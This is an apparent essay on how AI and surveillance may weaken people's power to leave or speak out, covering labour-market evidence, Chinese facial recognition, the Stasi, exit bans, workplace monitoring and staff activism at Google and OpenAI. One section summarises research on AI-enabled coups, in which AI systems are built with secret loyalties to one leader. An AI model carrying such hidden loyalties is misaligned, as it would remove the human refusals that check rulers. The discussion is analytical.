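The threshold also depends on who controls the machines. If the state owned them and kept everything they produced, the threshold would fall from a third to a sixth. If private owners could hold the government to the low rate because they could move the machines abroad, it would rise to five sixths. The owners' good exit option might then make citizens safer, although the owners would also want things from the government.

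The formula's weakness is its assumption that the government gets the AI's output only if the citizen leaves. This assumption is reasonable if the AI takes over her job or her office. But if the government could run the machines alongside her and tax both, it would still lose all of her tax when she left. This second case is closer to what oil did to Kuwait's merchants. AI could weaken people's position in both ways.

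### How much labor has AI replaced so far?

Nobody has measured how much employers would lose if their remaining workers walked out. Employment figures are only indirect evidence, because they show whether employers have reduced their staff.

The most discussed figures concern young Americans and come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, covers the period from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations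 is therefore about 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. This gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the decline among young workers seems to come more from reduced hiring than from dismissals.

Critics doubt that AI is the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They think rising interest rates explain the timing better. Morgan Frank and colleagues found something similar. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found in a public survey that unemployment had risen less for workers in the more exposed occupations, though the survey is too small to support strong conclusions about people in their early twenties.

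Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening well after interest rates had peaked. They also give three reasons for caution: the gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before many people used generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Evidence from other countries is also mixed. In Germany, the ifo Institute counted 14 percent fewer full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI than in 2022, while total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8 percent, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that Statistics Canada found no such pattern. The hiring rate for people under 30 fell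 from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI seemed most likely to replace workers.

Data on individual firms give more direct evidence because they show which firms use AI. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, compared employment at each Danish firm with its own earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11 percent further below trend than at firms that had not. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not dismiss more people. These firms employ too few people for the effect to show in national employment. However, firms chose whether to adopt AI, and some may have adopted it because they already expected to grow more slowly.

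In December 2026, the OECD's *The employment impact of AI* concluded from surveys in 14 countries that AI had not caused widespread job losses. Among employers that used AI, 11 percent had cut staff in the previous year, and 9 percent of these (about 1 percent of all AI-using employers) called AI the main reason, according to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, a Serbian report on the survey. Among employers that did not use AI, 12 percent had cut staff, according to Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*.

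Executives don't expect a sudden change either. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries, and on average they expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years. They may be underestimating the loss, since AI is improving quickly and companies take years to reorganize around a new technology. For now, though, most experienced workers would seriously harm their employers if they walked out together. If anyone has lost bargaining power, it is probably young people looking for a first office job.

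### Would people still have something to withhold?

Many economists expect people to keep working even if AI becomes better than they are at everything. They argue from comparative advantage, the principle that a scarce resource should go to its most valuable use. Suppose a company can use an hour of AI server time either to design drugs, which earns it $600, or to do paperwork that would take a clerk 30 hours. The company earns more by using the server for drug design and hiring a clerk for the paperwork, as long as the clerk's wage is below $20 an hour.

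If the argument is right, people will still have work, but it may not pay a living wage. If companies build so many servers that another hour of drug design earns only $60, the clerk's hour is worth at most $2. That is also the most the company would lose if she walked out for an hour, so her bargaining power falls along with her wage. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If that is right, workers could learn little from good wages in the early years about how strong their position will be later.

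People may also prefer humans to AI for some jobs, such as teaching. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that parents may still want human teachers, but nobody powerful will have a reason to fund the schools. This applies only to families who have neither money nor a vote that counts. Parents with savings could pay for a teacher themselves, and a government that needed parents' votes would have a reason to fund schools.

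Another objection is that companies need customers. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and most of them live on wages. But a company that gives its former workers $100 to spend on its products has given those products away. Each company would also prefer that other companies support the customers. Drago and Laine expect owners to trade more with one another, in land, energy, chips and robots, while cafés and other businesses that serve ordinary people decline. Those businesses would lose money long before they disappeared, so they might at least join their customers in demanding that the government support people's incomes.

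Ownership is a more promising answer, because people who own shares in the AI economy could live without wages and move their money more easily than workers can move themselves. But few people now own enough. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households hold nearly 90 percent of household-owned shares, and the poorer half hold about 1 percent. Even Norway's oil fund, worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, would pay each of them only about $9,000 a year at the 3 percent its governments aim to spend. AI might make capital far more productive, but people would still need a lot of it to replace a salary.

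A government could instead tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on the state just when it had stopped depending on them, which would give the government economic leverage over its citizens. Alaska pays its residents some of its oil wealth every year, and in 2016 its governor cut the payment roughly in half to help balance the budget. Company shares that people own are harder to take away, provided courts protect small owners from the government and the companies' managers.

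### Soldiers, police and officials

Workers put pressure on a government by withdrawing what they produce. Soldiers and officials can also stop it from carrying out a decision. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. A special-forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to have the lawmakers dragged out, and that he had not done so. Enough lawmakers got in to vote against martial law within hours.

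An official who refuses an order can also alert the public. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. Nixon found a third official to fire the prosecutor that evening, but the resignations showed the country how serious the matter was, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. Software that carried out the same order would not alert the public by resigning.

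Kulveit and colleagues think the security forces restrain a government because their members can refuse particular orders and because the government has to avoid harming the part of the population they come from. AI could weaken both restraints with fewer machines than it would take to run an economy. East Germany's government had 8,000 armed men in Leipzig on October 9, 1989. If machines had done nine tenths of their work, it would have needed only 800 men, and it could have chosen them for their loyalty and paid them well.

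*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the most extreme case. People who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, but AI might remove that need. Developers could build AI systems to obey one leader, or give them secret loyalties. A few people in a government or an AI company might also have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup requires people who intend it. It could also happen before AI has replaced most ordinary workers, when strikes would still hurt the new rulers.

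AI systems might also refuse orders if their developers trained them to. That would be a useful safeguard, but whoever controlled the training could remove it. Soldiers also differ from one another, so a commander can't be sure how many will obey, whereas thousands of copies of one AI system would probably all obey or all refuse.

Machines need fuel, parts and repairs, and the people who provide these could also refuse, as Iran's oil workers did in 1978. No government yet polices its people mainly with machines. Refusals have mattered in the historical cases, but estimating how soon AI could make them irrelevant requires a technical forecast.

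### Votes without work

Retired people already have a lot of influence without working. OECD countries spend an average of about 8 percent of national income on public pensions, and politicians rarely dare to cut them because older people vote in large numbers. Pensioners sometimes get their way even where elections matter less. In January 2005, Russian pensioners blocked roads after the government replaced benefits such as free bus travel with small cash payments. The government soon raised pensions, and many regions restored cheap travel.

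The political influence of pensioners is a good objection to any claim that only productive people get a hearing. But pensioners have relatives who work and pay taxes, and nearly everyone expects to be old one day. Police officers may also hesitate to beat elderly protesters. A population in which hardly anyone worked would have fewer such allies. States have also sometimes denied dependent people the vote. Until 1918, Britain took it away from men who received poor relief.

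As long as elections are honest, a government depends on its voters no matter how little they produce. Parties could then compete by offering people a bigger share of AI profits, which would make automation much less dangerous for democracies than for dictatorships. Drago and Laine accept part of this argument. They cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

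They nevertheless expect economic incentives to prevail in the long run. *The Intelligence Curse* gives the example of bronze weapons, which were so scarce that a small elite of charioteers could dominate everyone else. Cheaper iron later armed whole infantries, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Such changes took many generations, so they don't show whether elections would survive automation for ten years or two hundred. Industrial countries with the same technology have also had quite different governments.

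A more gradual danger is that elections continue but have less influence on government. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them, until neither they nor the voters can understand what the state is doing. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, worry more about inequality. If AI enriches a few owners, they can buy more political influence and block the taxes that would reduce their wealth.

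Elections have also relied on people's ability to withhold their work. In March 1920, rebel troops took over Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, the head of a new German government. The army's leaders would not fire on the rebels. The trade unions and the Social Democrats called a general strike, and millions of workers shut down the trains, gas and electricity. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. Kapp gave up after four days. In an automated city, the trains and power stations could have kept running without the strikers, and the elected government would have had to hope that whoever controlled the machines refused to work for Kapp.

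## What does pervasive monitoring do to leaving and speaking out?

Monitoring can weaken exit and voice even where employers and rulers still need people's work. Speaking out is more dangerous if those in charge can find out who spoke, and leaving or hiding money without their knowledge is harder. They can also use monitoring to learn who is discontented, but monitoring doesn't make them lose anything by ignoring that discontent.

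In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers in a country of 16 million people, but it couldn't follow most of what people told one another. If every East German had sent 20 text messages a day and each officer could read 2,000, the Stasi would have needed 160,000 officers to read them all. AI can do much of this reading and can also match faces, bookings and payments, so a government has less need to choose a few people to watch closely.

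### Why people hide their opinions

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses cases like Iran's to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977 a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability and the Shah's position as very secure, but he fled sixteen months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, had privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978 his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

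Kuran calls it preference falsification when a person hides the opinion she would express in a secret ballot and publicly expresses a different one because honesty would harm her too much. In his model, one person has too little influence to change the government, so she decides whether to join the opposition by considering only what would happen to her. She dislikes lying, but she may lose friends or a job by joining, and she has more to lose while the opposition is small. As it grows, joining gets safer, and the people who hate the government most tend to switch sides first. A government may therefore look secure until some minor event leads a few people to switch and their example encourages others.

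Suppose ten colleagues all want the government to fall. The first would protest alone, the second would join if one other person were protesting, the third if two were, and so on up to the tenth. Once the first goes out, all ten end up protesting. But if the police arrest her the night before, nobody protests, although the other nine haven't changed their minds. If the police instead made protest slightly riskier for everyone, so that each of the other nine wanted one more companion than before, the first would protest and nobody would join her.

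Monitoring also makes it less safe to march in a crowd. Suppose going to prison counts as a loss of 100. If the police can identify and jail one marcher in 50, each marcher's expected loss is 2. If cameras let the police identify and jail half of the marchers afterward, the expected loss rises to 50. A government couldn't easily jail half of a very large crowd, but it could fine the people it identified or have them fired.

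Expecting a larger crowd doesn't always make people more likely to join a protest. In an experiment reported in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni and three co-authors told some university students how many of their fellow students planned to join a 2016 democracy march in Hong Kong. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, perhaps because they felt less needed. The march was a legal annual event, so the students needed a crowd's protection less than Iranians did in 1978.

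### Facial recognition and arrests in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. It combined 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of purchases by local police and other security agencies. These agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. A simple comparison would be misleading because the technology went to places that already had more unrest.

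Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. Some weather makes it easier for people to gather, particularly when others in the country are already protesting. Such weather led to less unrest where the police had previously bought more facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation larger stock of the technology reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and a similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by half. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably isn't just due to better-run local governments.

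The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the police chose where to buy the technology. Beraja and colleagues caution that China's political stability doesn't rest primarily on AI. But the effect was similar for protests and for demands, such as requests for aid or a change of policy. Facial recognition may therefore have discouraged complaints from which officials could have learned what was wrong. Police departments that bought it also hired fewer officers the following year, leaving fewer people who could refuse an order.

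A government that can identify its most determined opponents may also have less reason to please everyone else. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that dictators often pay for welfare because they can't tell who is dangerous. Welfare doesn't win over radicals, but it keeps moderates from joining them. Suppose a town has 1,000 discontented people, ten of whom would organize a protest. A $500,000 clinic would keep the other 990 from joining. If the government can identify the ten, it can jail them instead for $20,000 each, or $200,000 in total.

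| What the police know | People they must jail to get all ten organizers | Cost of jailing them | What the town does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 100 | $2 million | Builds the clinic |
| A fair amount | 20 | $400,000 | Jails 20 people |
| Exactly who the organizers are | 10 | $200,000 | Jails ten people |

The 990 moderates lose the clinic although the police never suspected most of them. They had benefited from the police's ignorance.

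Xu tested this idea on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance program that China built in phases. About 40 prefectures finished the first phase, mainly population databases and identity checks, by 2005. Spending on local police and courts then rose 4 to 12 percent more in counties in those prefectures than elsewhere. In the second phase, 660 counties got networks of street cameras before the rest of the country. Each of these counties then detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, compared with an average of 0.13.

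Spending on welfare and farming also grew more slowly in the counties that finished the first phase early. The shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the extra spending on security, so the police budget can't explain all of it. The prisoner figures are less reliable, because human rights groups compiled them and must have missed many cases. The difference in arrests had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may already have jailed most dissidents by then, or that people had learned to hide.

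In Hirschman's account, customers benefit when a firm learns they are unhappy, because the firm wants to keep them. But the local officials in Xu's study had little use for dissidents, so they jailed some of those they learned about.

### Lasting damage from informers

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, found that after reunification, people in areas of East Germany where the Stasi had more informers trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes and higher unemployment. Because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already troublesome, the researchers compared areas near the borders between districts, whose Stasi offices had recruited at different rates.

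IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, which summarizes an early version of the research, says election turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without any spying. In a 2016 version, Lichter and Löffler also found that more people moved away from heavily spied-on counties in the 1990s and 2000s, years after voting and leaving had become safe.

These results may not apply to cameras and software. East Germans learned to distrust their friends because any of them might be an informer, and protest in Leipzig spread mainly among friends. Digital surveillance doesn't need friends to inform on each other, so it may do less damage to trust. But friends who still trust each other can't organize much if the police can read their messages.

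### What China's censors remove

Governments can also keep people from finding out that others agree with them. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones were taken down. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies often stayed up. Censors were much more likely to remove posts about events that might bring crowds together, even if the posts supported the government. King, Pan and Roberts later wrote their own posts on 100 sites and found the same pattern.

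If they are right, the censors let leaders learn what people dislike while making it harder for people to act on it together. Later research suggests that the censors were less consistent than this. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky reexamined the evidence in 2019 and concluded that much of the criticism that stayed up answered official requests for comment, and that censors tolerated unsolicited criticism less. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu found in 2017 that a great many posts about protests and strikes stayed up on Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter, between 2009 and 2013. Such posts could warn officials that a protest was coming.

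Most of this evidence is also old. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe how the government tightened censorship after Xi came to power in late 2012. In September 2025 the internet regulator began a two-month campaign against pessimistic content, including claims that hard work is useless. Young people who post such claims aren't organizing protests, but they are telling the government something about the economy. When censors delete these posts, the government loses information that King and his colleagues thought it wanted.

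### How phones help protesters

Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, contrasts today's digital repression with the hopes for "liberation technology" around the time of the Arab uprisings. Those hopes had some basis. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied the Russian social network VK in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020). VK spread first to the home towns of its founder's fellow students, for reasons that had little to do with local politics. When Russians protested against election fraud in December 2011, a city with 10 percent more VK users had about 19 percent more protesters. VK didn't make people more critical of the government, so it probably helped people who were already angry to coordinate.

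The Russian government later gained more control over such networks. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, left Russia in 2014, saying he had refused to hand over data on Ukrainian protest organizers. Since September 2025, Russia has required phones sold there to come with Max, a state-backed messaging app.

Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms that same month, and young people protested against the ban and corruption. Police killed 19 people on September 8, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Thousands of protesters then used Discord, a chat service, to debate who should lead an interim government. Their choice, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, took office that week. But Nepal had elections and fairly weak surveillance, so it shows little about what protesters could do in China.

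Some Chinese protests have also succeeded. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, people in many cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against COVID lockdowns. Police used phone location data to find some of them, yet the government dropped most of its restrictions within two weeks. The protests were not the only cause, since the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering. But the protesters had the advantage Schoppa sees in captive citizens, because nearly everyone had the same grievance and nobody could escape it alone.

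Local protest continues in China. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor recorded nearly 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2025, 45 percent more than a year earlier. Many involved unpaid workers or home buyers whose developers never finished their apartments. Monitoring seems to have made national opposition very difficult without stopping local protests over wages and housing.

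When monitoring fails to prevent protest, a government may cut off communication and turn to force, as Iran's did. In March 2025 United Nations investigators described how the Iranian government used drones, facial recognition and a reporting app to enforce the dress code for women. Protests over the collapsing currency still spread across the country at the end of that year. In January 2026 the government cut off the internet and its forces shot into the crowds. By the government's own count, more than 3,000 people died.

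### Leaving without permission

A government with good records doesn't need a wall like East Germany's, because it can let most people travel and stop only the ones it wants to keep or punish. In China, courts and police can bar someone from leaving over a criminal investigation or a business dispute, and many people find out only at the airport. In July 2025 Wells Fargo suspended travel to China after the authorities stopped one of its American bankers from leaving. China's foreign ministry said she was involved in a criminal case.

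Some exit bans seem to protect something the government depends on. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that the authorities had told two of the founders not to leave China while officials reviewed the sale. A person under an exit ban can't credibly threaten to leave, so a government that needs her can keep her without making concessions.

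Digital records also make quiet evasion harder. Russian men used to avoid the draft by not answering the door, because an officer had to hand them the summons. Under a 2023 law, a summons counts as delivered seven days after it appears in an electronic register, even if the man never sees it. He then can't legally leave the country. If he doesn't report within 20 days, he can also lose the right to drive or take out a loan.

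Governments can apply similar controls when people buy tickets. In 2018 China's credit authorities blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets, mostly by people who had ignored court orders to pay debts or fines. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for tracking Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The proposed system would have compared travel bookings with police records. OpenAI didn't know whether anyone had built the system.

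Money has become easier to trace too. Montesquieu's merchants could protect their wealth by hiding it, but more than 100 countries and territories now automatically share information about foreigners' bank accounts. The EU Tax Observatory estimated in 2023 that this had cut offshore tax evasion by about two thirds in less than ten years. In January 2026 dozens of countries began requiring cryptocurrency exchanges to collect similar information. Elected governments can use these records to tax rich people who used to avoid paying, but people who hide their savings from a predatory ruler also lose the protection of secrecy.

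The taxpayer in Clark and colleagues' game could threaten to leave because she would keep $70,000 elsewhere and only $60,000 if she stayed and paid the new tax rate. Suppose the $70,000 depended on a hidden account, and that she would keep only $55,000 by leaving once the government could find and tax it. She would then be better off staying, so even a patient government would have no reason to lower her taxes.

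Financial records can also help governments punish critics who have already left. In July 2025 Hong Kong police offered rewards for information leading to the arrest of more activists abroad. In February 2026 a court convicted the father of Anna Kwok, an activist in the United States, of trying to handle her assets because he had tried to cash in an insurance policy he bought for her when she was a small child. An emigrant with family at home may therefore stay silent even where her new government protects free speech.

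Democracies can also use financial records against protesters. In February 2022 Canada's government invoked emergency powers against truckers blockading Ottawa, and banks froze more than 200 accounts. For foreigners, the threat may be forced departure. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders for signs of support for Hamas. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government's policy of deporting noncitizens over pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. The students couldn't vote, but they could use the courts, which few Chinese or Iranian protesters can do with much hope of success.

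Technology also opens exits. Migrants compare routes and smugglers' prices in group chats, and people whose currency is collapsing can keep their savings in digital dollars. These tools help most where the government is unable or unwilling to monitor them.

### Monitoring at work

Employers can monitor people more closely than most governments can, because workers agree to it when they take the job. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers, published in 2025, 90 percent of American firms and 79 percent of firms in four European countries used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

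In 2022, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined the results of 94 samples of workers. They found no sign that electronic monitoring improved performance on average, but it slightly increased stress.

Monitoring can discourage workers from organizing before they have made any demands. In 2020 *Business Insider* reported that Whole Foods, a grocery chain owned by Amazon, scored its stores on the risk that employees would form a union. The scores used more than two dozen measures, including turnover and the distance to the nearest union office. In October 2022 the general counsel of the US National Labor Relations Board proposed treating surveillance as presumptively illegal if it would discourage a reasonable employee from organizing. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

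Capasso (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, argues that exit and voice aren't enough to protect workers managed by AI systems. Her main example is Deliveroo, a food-delivery company that ranked its Italian riders by reliability and participation. Riders with better scores got priority for future work. The software treated all late cancellations alike, so riders could lose priority for going on strike or falling ill. Unions sued, and in December 2020 a court in Bologna found the system discriminatory and ordered Deliveroo to compensate them. According to Capasso, however, the algorithm did not change.

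Deliveroo's scoring made each rider lose more by striking, without anyone threatening the strikers. A manager who punishes strikers has to decide to do it, and they can accuse him of it. But Deliveroo's riders first had to work out how the scores were affecting them. Some platform workers have responded by hiding their location or by riding slowly to avoid distant jobs. Capasso considers such individual tricks insufficient because they leave the rules unchanged.

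Capasso also doubts that quitting helps much. A worker may leave one delivery company and find that the others use similar software. Applicants with foreign names sometimes change their profiles to get past automated screening, which suggests that they expect the same treatment everywhere. Capasso compares this to a choice between masters, arguing that if every employer uses the same methods, leaving one doesn't free the worker from them. Hirschman described a similar problem for customers who switch among equally bad firms.

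Capasso wants workers to have an equal say in the rules that govern their work, including how employers design and use such software. This still fits Hirschman's definition of voice, which includes collective petitions and appeals to higher authority. Her argument is therefore stronger against relying on individual complaints than against voice in general. She uses examples and political theory and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. The Bologna case shows that a union could challenge an algorithm in court, though it won less than it wanted.

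Monitoring may also let employers learn who could really leave. Suppose a hospital needs three nurses who could earn $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000 elsewhere. If it can't tell them apart, it has to pay each of them $70,000, or $210,000 in total. If it can estimate each nurse's alternatives from her job searches, debts and family ties, it can keep all three for about $180,000, and the nurse with the lowest outside pay loses the most, about $20,000. Governments could likewise limit concessions to people who would otherwise leave, so people who now get them by bluffing would lose them.

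### Can surveillance replace voice?

Kuran told Persuasion, an online magazine, that revolutions would be easy to foresee if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. Digital surveillance might let a ruler learn those preferences while citizens still couldn't learn one another's. The ruler could then find out what was going wrong without allowing elections or protests. *China’s Inclusive Authoritarianism* (2022), an essay in Noema magazine, attributes the failures of the old socialist states partly to a lack of feedback, which open societies got from markets, elections and free speech. It adds that digital media now overwhelm democracies with feedback, so more of it doesn't always help.

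Surveillance can replace voice fairly well when machines can measure the problem. Chinese local officials had reason to understate air pollution because their superiors judged them on it. Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that reported particle pollution rose by 35 percent as soon as automatic monitors began sending readings directly to the central government. Beijing could then see which cities had misled it. The government had already decided to reduce pollution, partly because city residents were angry about it, and the monitors helped.

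Opinions are harder to measure because people change what they say when they know someone is listening. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI can make autocrats more confident in their mistakes. Censorship and fear shape the data, software trained on that data confirms what the leaders already believe, and subordinates are afraid to correct them. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this with AI models that identify politically sensitive posts on Chinese social media. He found that existing repression makes such models less accurate, since people who censor themselves leave less for the models to learn from. Data from places where people speak more freely can help correct this, so a repressive government may benefit from free speech elsewhere.

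Rulers can also watch what people do, which is harder to fake than what they say. Someone who praises the currency while buying gold reveals what she thinks of it. But as with silent exit, the government can't learn from her purchase which policy worries her or what would restore her confidence.

Xu's and Yang's findings are more compatible than they seem. The police need only a few facts to find an organizer, such as whom she called and where she went, but to learn whether a pension reform is working, a government needs honest answers from people who have no reason to trust it. Surveillance may therefore provide information that is good enough to prevent protest but too poor to guide policy. Xu warns that more repression may make people hide their opinions and worsen the ruler's information in the long run.

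Local officials can also use surveillance to keep bad news from their superiors. In the system Xu describes, the police received an alert when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, and could stop him before he complained there. In June 2022 officials in Henan province changed the COVID health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers to red, the code for people who had to isolate. Many had planned to travel to the provincial capital to protest because they couldn't withdraw their savings. This time the news got out, and the authorities punished five officials.

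The same thing can happen with a system that the central government built to inform itself. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China created an online network for hospitals to report infectious diseases directly to Beijing. When a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local officials discouraged hospitals from using it. Li Wenliang, a doctor, warned his colleagues in a private chat that the government could monitor. He was right, but the government used what it learned there to silence him, and police reprimanded him.

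Even perfect information wouldn't give a ruler a reason to act. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu came close to testing this in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016). They sent requests for help with welfare payments to the governments of more than 2,000 Chinese counties. About a third answered the basic request. When the request also mentioned that people might act together, or that the writer might complain to higher officials, the response rate rose by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. Every version described the same problem, but some officials answered only when ignoring it might get them into trouble. A county government that can arrest the organizers before people act, or stop the writer from reaching higher officials, has less reason to answer.

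## Do exit and voice work on the companies that build AI?

Employees of AI companies have more leverage than Chinese petitioners or Deliveroo riders. They see how new systems behave before regulators do, and rival companies are eager to hire many of them. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed the early successes of their activism to a shared culture and a shortage of people with their skills. He cites a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers in general.

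### Google's work for the Pentagon

In September 2017, Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Journalists revealed it the following March. Employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. They also asked him to enforce a clear policy against such projects, according to Gray (2018), *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. More than 6,400 people, about one in 13 employees of Google's parent company, signed the petition, and at least 13 resigned, according to The Express Tribune's *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees*. On June 1, 2018, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance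 that violated international norms.

The Intercept (2018) reported that Google's executives had tried to conceal the contract behind another contractor, so they probably expected it to be unpopular. They learned from the petition how many employees objected. Thirteen resignations could hardly hurt a company of some 85,000 people, but thousands of other signers could have found similar jobs elsewhere. According to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018), Greene told staff that the backlash had been bad for the company. Giving in was also fairly cheap. The contract was worth $9 million, and even the $250 million a year Google eventually hoped to earn was less than 0.2 percent of its 2018 revenue.

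The petitioners got most of what they wanted, so by their standards this was a correction. People who wanted the American military to have the best available AI would call it a mistake. Google never promised to give up other military AI work, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. The correction also didn't last, since Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Two Google executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together (Fortune, 2025).

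Employees tried again in 2026, when the Pentagon demanded the right to use AI companies' models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused because it would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human oversight. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse too. Engadget counted over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand. Both companies signed contracts with the Pentagon anyway. Around a thousand Google employees, roughly one in 190, then signed another letter opposing Google's deal, and management replied that it "proudly" worked with the military.

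Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that since 2018 layoffs had weakened employees' position and Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Some employees hadn't heard of the new contract. Those who objected also had fewer places to go, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar terms. Refusing had become riskier for Google too, because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

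### OpenAI's staff against its board

OpenAI's employees made a much bigger threat in November 2023, for a different purpose. On November 17 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to see that AI benefited humanity, even at investors' expense. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned that week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

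The employees' threat to leave was very credible. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, and it already had the computers and the rights to use OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much the same work there. Because nearly all of them had signed the letter, each could also expect the others to leave, which would have left the directors running a company with almost no staff. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

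OpenAI's directors had barely explained their decision to remove Altman, so most employees couldn't judge whether he had misled the board. One of the directors, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the affair concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, but by then the employees had already secured his return. Their success also showed that the board could not dismiss Altman while the staff supported him, which weakened one of the few formal checks on him.

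### Warnings about safety

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in spring 2024, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost his family about 85 percent of its wealth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI dropped the terms and Altman said he was embarrassed. This was a real correction, but OpenAI gave up little by making it because it needed to keep recruiting.

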